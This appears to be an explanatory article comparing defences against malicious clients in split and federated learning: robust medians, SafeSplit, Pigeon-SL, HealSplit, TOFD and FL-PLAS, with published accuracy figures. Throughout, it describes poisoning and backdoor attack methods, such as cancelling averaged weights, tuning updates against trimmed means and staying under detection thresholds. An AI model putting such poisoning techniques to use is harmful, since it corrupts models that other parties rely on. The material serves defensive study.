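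Suppose one weight in every bank's extractor is 1 after pretraining. At the end of the next SplitFed round, nine banks submit 1 and the tenth submits −9. The average is 0, so all ten banks continue from 0. Federated averaging exposes every layer of the network to this attack. Sequential split learning is worse because the next bank starts from −9, with no averaging to dilute it, and loses the weight it learned in isolation.

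### Keeping the extractors private

The banks could preserve the isolation by never sharing their extractors. Each bank would pretrain its extractor alone with the server and freeze it, and the server would then train a single set of upper layers on the embeddings from all ten banks. A dishonest bank could spoil its own extractor with false labels and later mislead the server's upper layers, but it couldn't affect the other extractors, because they wouldn't depend on its messages. This design is an inference from the argument for isolation, not an experimental result.

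The banks would lose much of the benefit of collaborating if each trained alone. With 12 banks of 5,000 customers each, every extractor would learn from 5,000 customers instead of 60,000. A retailer in a vertical system loses less, because it still trains on all the customers it shares with the server.

The extractors may also be incompatible. One bank's extractor might output (1, 0) for likely defaulters and (0, 1) for safe borrowers, while another's does the opposite. Each works well with its own temporary head, but the shared upper layers would receive contradictory examples. The server could add a small translation layer for each bank, but it would have to train each layer on that bank's data alone. If a suitable public encoder exists, all the banks can use it with frozen weights, which avoids both the shortage of data and the incompatibility.

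Purification wouldn't work here, because each customer belongs to only one bank. The server can only compare customers with each other, as *SecureSplit* does in the vertical setting.

Most defences for these systems therefore let the clients share weights and try to limit the harm.

### Averages that resist outliers

The simplest change is to replace the mean with the median or a trimmed mean. Suppose five banks return the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 20 for the same weight, and the 20 is false. The mean is 4.88, far from the honest banks' mean of 1.1. The median, the middle value, is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and the m smallest values and averages the rest. With m = 1, it is (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5)/3 = 1.2. The server repeats the calculation for every weight.

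The attacker still has a little influence, but whatever it sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 and the trimmed mean between 0.97 and 1.2. If a second bank also sends 20 instead of its honest 1.5, the median is still 1.1, but the trimmed mean rises to 7.37. The server therefore has to set m to at least the number of attackers. With three attackers out of five, neither rule works.

A shift of 0.1 in one weight may not matter, but an attacker can push each of a network's many thousands or millions of weights in a harmful direction in every round. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* measured the effect in 2022 with an attack designed for these two rules. The attacker averages the honest updates and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, choosing the multiple that moves the aggregated result as far as possible from the honest average.

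The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy AlexNet and VGG11 lost to the attack, depending on how much of each network the clients ran.

| Part run by the client | AlexNet, trimmed mean | AlexNet, median | VGG11, trimmed mean | VGG11, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 9.1 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Middle | 29.4 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 36.9 |
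| Largest | 41.4 | 29.1 | 46.0 | 39.5 |
| Whole network (federated averaging) | 49.3 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 39.5 |

In the study's headline result, SplitFed loses about a fifth as much accuracy as federated learning (9.1 points against 49.3). This result is for AlexNet with the trimmed mean and the smallest client part. With the median and the largest client part, SplitFed is no safer than federated learning. A small client part helps because the attacker controls fewer weights, but it also makes it easier for the server to reconstruct the clients' raw data from the embeddings.

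Accuracy began to fall when only 2% of the clients were malicious and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

An attacker can do serious damage without tampering with any weights. In 2023, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* tested dishonest clients that changed only their own labels. In one task, five clients learned to classify heartbeats from electrocardiograms. When each client ran two convolutional layers, one dishonest client reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 87.0%, and two reduced it to 33.9%. The paper reports the second result as a 61.9% drop, which is relative to the starting accuracy; the absolute drop is 55 percentage points. When each client ran three layers, one dishonest client reduced accuracy to about 75%, and two reduced it to 26.5%.

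The same attack did much less harm on handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.9% with four dishonest clients out of ten and the smaller client part. The heartbeat results are more worrying for a small group of banks, where two dishonest members may make up 40% of the clients.

Robust averaging only partly protects SplitFed against malicious clients. The second server can take the median of the extractors, but the main server still trains its own layers on false labels and embeddings. Sequential split learning can't use a median this way because each client starts from different weights, so there are no parallel updates to combine.

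### SafeSplit: returning to an earlier state

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) lets the server undo a suspicious client's turn before the next client starts. It addresses U-shaped split learning, in which a dishonest client controls its data, labels and loss, and the server can examine only its own middle layers.

The defence is based on the idea that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned from honest clients, so planting one requires larger or different weight changes than ordinary training does. With N clients, it works as follows.

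1. When a client finishes its turn, the server saves a copy of its layers. It keeps the last N copies.
2. For every copy, it takes the change in the weights during that turn and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses a table of numbers as a sum of waves. It keeps only the slow waves, because new behaviour mainly affects these.
3. It measures the distances between the transformed changes. Each copy's first score is the sum of its N/2 + 1 smallest distances.
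4. It calculates a second score from how the weights rotate. It takes the arctangent of every weight, subtracts the value from before the turn and divides by 2π. A copy scores high if its rotation is unlike that of most others.
5. A copy passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The server returns to the most recent copy that passes, and the next client starts from the first and last layers that belong to it.

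With ten clients, each list contains six of the ten copies, so at least two copies are on both lists and the server always has a copy to return to. But each list also leaves out four copies, even when every client is honest. If the honest copies were ranked at random, the newest one would fail at least 40% of the time, and the server would discard a lot of useful training. Rieger and colleagues let a client whose turn was undone train again in the next round, so an honest client loses one turn when the server makes a mistake.

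The main experiments used ten clients, two of them malicious. Most of the triggers were small rectangles added to the image. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attackers instead taught the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
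| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, added pattern | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

The defence stopped nearly all the backdoors, with a clear loss of clean accuracy only in the striped-background test. When the attacker knew the server's weights and trained its backdoor with a penalty for unusual rotation, the attack success rate stayed at 0%, probably because the attacker still had to pass the defence's other test. A similar penalty aimed at the first score didn't help the attacker either.

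SafeSplit assumes that at most N/2 − 1 of the N clients are malicious, for example four out of ten. It also has to store copies of the server's part of the network. For the ResNet-18 used in the CIFAR-10 tests, that part has 11.2 million weights, so ten copies take up about 450 MB at four bytes per weight.

Each client signs its first and last layers and passes them to the next client, never to the server. The signature shows which client produced the layers, but not whether that client altered them after an honest training session.

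### Pigeon-SL: enough groups for one to be honest

Park and colleagues' method, Pigeon-SL, checks for this kind of alteration and limits an attacker's influence in a different way, using the pigeonhole principle it is named after. If at most N clients are malicious and the server divides all the clients into N + 1 groups, at least one group has no malicious client.

Take 12 clients, of which at most three are malicious, so N = 3. One round goes as follows.

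1. The server randomly divides the clients into four groups of three. All groups start from the same weights.
2. The three clients in each group take turns, as in ordinary split learning. The server keeps a separate copy of its own layers for each group.
3. The last client in each group runs the group's extractor on a shared validation set and sends the embeddings. The validation set had 3,000 samples in the experiments.
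4. The server calculates each group's validation loss, keeps the weights of the group with the lowest loss and discards the other three sets.
5. The last client of the chosen group passes its extractor to the first client of every group in the next round, and the server forms new groups.

Random grouping often leaves more than one honest group. The three attackers end up in three different groups in 49% of rounds, in two groups in another 49%, and in the same group in the remaining 2%. If there are four attackers, more than the server planned for, each group contains one of them in 16% of rounds, leaving no honest group.

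A dishonest client at the end of the chosen group could send good embeddings for validation and then pass on a damaged extractor. To prevent this, the first clients of the next round's four groups also send embeddings of the validation samples. With at most three attackers, at least one of these four clients is honest, and if the extractor is damaged, that client's embeddings will differ from the ones the server received before. The server then goes back and chooses another group. However, a dishonest first client could presumably send wrong embeddings to make the server reject a good group.

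The server may not choose an honest group even when one exists. Park and colleagues argue that if a group with an attacker has the lowest loss, its honest members must have outweighed the attacker. That is reasonable for attacks that lower accuracy, but a backdoor hardly changes the loss on clean samples. If the backdoor had no effect on the validation loss, the server would choose a group with at least one attacker in about 62% of rounds. The clients also know the validation samples in advance, so an attacker could train on them to lower its group's validation loss.

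The experiments covered three attacks, none of them a backdoor. Malicious clients shifted every label by three classes, replaced 90% of each embedding with noise, or reversed the returned gradients. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 20, ordinary split learning learned nothing when the attackers falsified embeddings, whereas Pigeon-SL trained successfully. The results, published as curves without exact accuracies, show slower training and lower accuracy as N increases.

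All the clients in these experiments drew their data from the same distribution. If one bank lends mainly to farmers but the validation set contains mostly city customers, the bank's group will have a higher loss even if every client in it is honest.

Discarding three of the four groups also wastes most of the training. Pigeon-SL+ compensates by having the chosen group train three more times before the next round. The published formulas give the following resource use per round with 5,000 samples per client.

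| Method | Embeddings sent for training and validation | Client turns that the server keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split learning | 60,000 | 12 |
| Pigeon-SL | 84,000 | 3 |
| Pigeon-SL+ | 129,000 | 12 |

Pigeon-SL+ therefore needs a little over twice the traffic of ordinary split learning for the same number of updates. In each round, the 12 turns it keeps come from only three clients. The server also chooses the group before the extra training, so an attacker in that group could behave well until it is chosen. Validating again after that training would be a sensible precaution.

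### HealSplit: replacing suspicious embeddings

In SplitFed, the server receives embeddings from all clients in the same round, so it can look for unusual ones before training on them. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) also replaces suspicious embeddings with artificial ones.

The server builds a graph in which two embeddings are connected if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Poisoned embeddings tend to form tight clusters with few connections to the rest. To find them, the server uses personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages, to spread scores along the connections. The server treats embeddings with low scores as poisoned, using a threshold that adapts to the distribution of scores in each round.

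The server then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the embeddings that passed. One part of a GAN generates artificial examples, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Because the generator is trained on little data, some of its embeddings may not fit their labels, so the server uses only those that another network classifies confidently and correctly. This network learns from two others, one trained on ordinary classification and one also trained to recognise poisoning.

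Xie and Lyu tested the method on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious. Accuracy was 97.2% without an attack and at least 92.4% under seven kinds of attack. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to about 10% when the attackers falsified their training data. The defence depends heavily on the checking network. When Xie and Lyu removed the training by the two other networks, accuracy under a combined attack on data and embeddings fell from 93.9% to 74.4%.

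An attacker who knows the method can choose poisoned embeddings whose scores resemble those of clean ones. This attack noticeably reduced accuracy, partly because the poisoned embeddings that escaped detection became training data for the GAN and the checking network.

HealSplit repairs the data the main server trains on, but the second server still averages all the extractors. A client can submit arbitrary extractor weights to the second server while sending harmless embeddings to the main server.

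### TOFD: filtering only the classes under attack

TOFD, a three-stage defence from the same research group in 2026, addresses some of these weaknesses. Xie and colleagues observe that an attacker may target only some classes. Honest clients can also have unusual data, and a good filter shouldn't mistake them for attackers.

In the first, the server examines each class separately. It compresses each client's embeddings for that class, summarises them by their mean and spread, and compares this summary with a running summary of embeddings it accepted in earlier rounds. Clients close to the running summary form a safe group. A client further away may still be admitted. To decide, the server calculates how much admitting the client would move the safe group's summary, and compares this with the largest movement that removing any single safe client would cause.

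Suppose four safe clients have means of 9, 10, 10 and 11 and equal amounts of data. Their joint mean is 10, and removing the client with 9 or 11 moves it by 0.33. Adding a suspect with a mean of 11.5 would move it by 0.3, so the server admits that client. Adding a suspect with a mean of 15 would move it by 1, so the server excludes that client and flags it as attacking the class.

In the second stage, the server drops any of such a client's embeddings for that class that are too far from the accepted ones. It keeps the client's other embeddings, including all those for other classes. The distance limit is looser for classes in which honest clients differ more.

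The third stage deals with poison that reaches the model through the averaged extractors. The server trains a second network on the rejected embeddings to learn the attacker's pattern. While training its own layers, the server penalises them if their predictions for the rejected embeddings agree with the second network's.

Xie and colleagues tested TOFD and HealSplit with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table compares their accuracies on MNIST with the earlier ones for ten clients, two of them malicious. In both cases, the clients had similar data.

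| What the attackers falsify | HealSplit, 10 clients | HealSplit, 100 clients | TOFD, 100 clients | Median, 10 clients | Median, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 96.9% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |
| Weights | 96.0% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 62.9% | 89.3% |
| Embeddings | 96.8% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Labels | 96.7% | 67.2% | 92.7% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Data and embeddings | 93.9% | 80.3% | 85.8% | 11.5% | 75.9% |
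| Weights and embeddings | 92.4% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 46.6% | 74.7% |
| Labels and embeddings | 93.9% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 59.9% | 76.3% |

TOFD did better than HealSplit and the median against every attack, but the exact figures deserve little trust because the older methods' results differ so much between the two sets of experiments. From the older experiments to the newer ones, HealSplit's accuracy under label falsification fell by almost 30 points, while the median's accuracy under the attack on data and embeddings rose from 11.5% to 75.9%. In the newer results, the simple median beats HealSplit whenever the attackers falsify labels. The number of clients and the length of training changed, and other settings may have too.

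Filtering individual embeddings is the most valuable part of TOFD. When the server instead discarded whole clients it found suspicious, accuracy under the attack on data and embeddings fell from 85.8% to 77.2%. When the clients' data differed more, it fell from 81.8% to 71.5%. Removing the third stage lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in either case.

Xie and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 5% to 25% in the harder setting, where clients' data differed. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 79.1% with TOFD and from 89.8% to 73.8% with HealSplit. An attacker can also keep the shift it causes just below the limit for admission to the safe group. TOFD lost accuracy under this attack but still did better than the other defences.

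### Federated averaging: judging clients by their loss

In federated averaging, each client returns a complete network, so a server with trusted labelled data can measure each network's loss on that data. Loss-based client clustering groups the clients by this loss and averages only the weights from the low-loss group.

Suppose five banks return networks with losses of 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 1.9 and 2.3 on the server's trusted customers. The server averages the first three and ignores the other two. Unlike the median, this method doesn't need an honest majority. If four banks returned networks with losses around 2 and the fifth returned one with a loss of 0.31, the server could continue with the fifth bank's network.

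It shares two weaknesses with Pigeon-SL: a network with a backdoor can have a low loss on clean data, and an honest bank with unusual customers can have a high loss. But the server evaluates the complete networks itself, so it can keep its trusted data secret and prevent an attacker from training on the test samples.

### FL-PLAS: sharing the extractor and keeping the classifier

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defends against backdoors without requiring trusted data or an honest majority. Each client divides its network into an extractor and a classifier, and after local training it uploads only the extractor. The server averages the extractors, and every client combines the result with its own classifier.

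A backdoor works only if the network detects the trigger and maps it to the attacker's chosen label. A dishonest client can train the shared extractor to respond to the trigger, but that mapping is mostly in the classifier, which other clients never receive.

Zhang and colleagues report low backdoor accuracy on three image datasets even when 90% of the clients were malicious. The attacks used visible triggers, relabelled images with certain natural features, or relabelled rare images. Most of the other defences they tried failed once more than half the clients were malicious. The exception was FLTrust, which compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

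FL-PLAS protects the classifiers and leaves the extractor exposed, which is the reverse of per-client pretraining. If all clients hold equal amounts of data and nine out of ten are malicious, the malicious clients supply nine tenths of the averaged extractor. Attackers who only want to ruin the model could send random weights, and the honest clients' classifiers would then receive features with little useful information. FL-PLAS's resistance to 90% malicious clients therefore applies to backdoors but not to untargeted poisoning.

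Every client also needs enough data to train a classifier. A small bank with 30 defaulters might do better with a shared one, despite the risk. Because the clients have different classifiers, two banks in the same partnership could make different decisions about the same applicant.

### Comparing the defences

The table includes the private-extractor design for comparison. M is the number of clients.

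| Arrangement | Defence | What it isolates or filters | Trusted data needed | Attackers tolerated | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Private extractors (reasoning only) | Isolates each extractor, but not the server's layers | None for the extractors | Any number for the extractors | Each extractor learns from one client's data |
| Sequential split learning | SafeSplit | Undoes turns that changed the server's layers unusually | None | At most M/2 − 1 | M saved copies, some lost honest turns |
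| Sequential split learning | Pigeon-SL+ | Discards all groups except the one with the lowest loss | Shared validation set | N, if the server forms N + 1 groups; backdoors untested | About twice the traffic with 12 clients and N = 3 |
| SplitFed | HealSplit | Replaces suspicious embeddings | None | No proven limit; mostly tested at 20% | Training several extra networks |
| SplitFed | TOFD | Filters embeddings in classes under attack | None, but a sound record of earlier embeddings | No proven limit; tested at 5% to 25% | Statistics for every class and one extra network |
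| Federated averaging, SplitFed extractors | Median | Limits extreme values of each weight | None | Fewer than half, with some remaining influence | Loses information from unusual honest clients |
| Federated averaging, SplitFed extractors | Trimmed mean | Drops the m largest and smallest values of each weight | None | At most m, and fewer than half | Needs an estimate of the number of attackers |
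| Federated averaging | Loss-based clustering | Drops networks with a high loss | Labelled data on the server | Possibly a majority, if their networks have a high loss | One evaluation per client and round |
| Federated averaging | FL-PLAS | Isolates each classifier, but not the extractor | None | Up to 90% in backdoor tests | Each client trains its own classifier |
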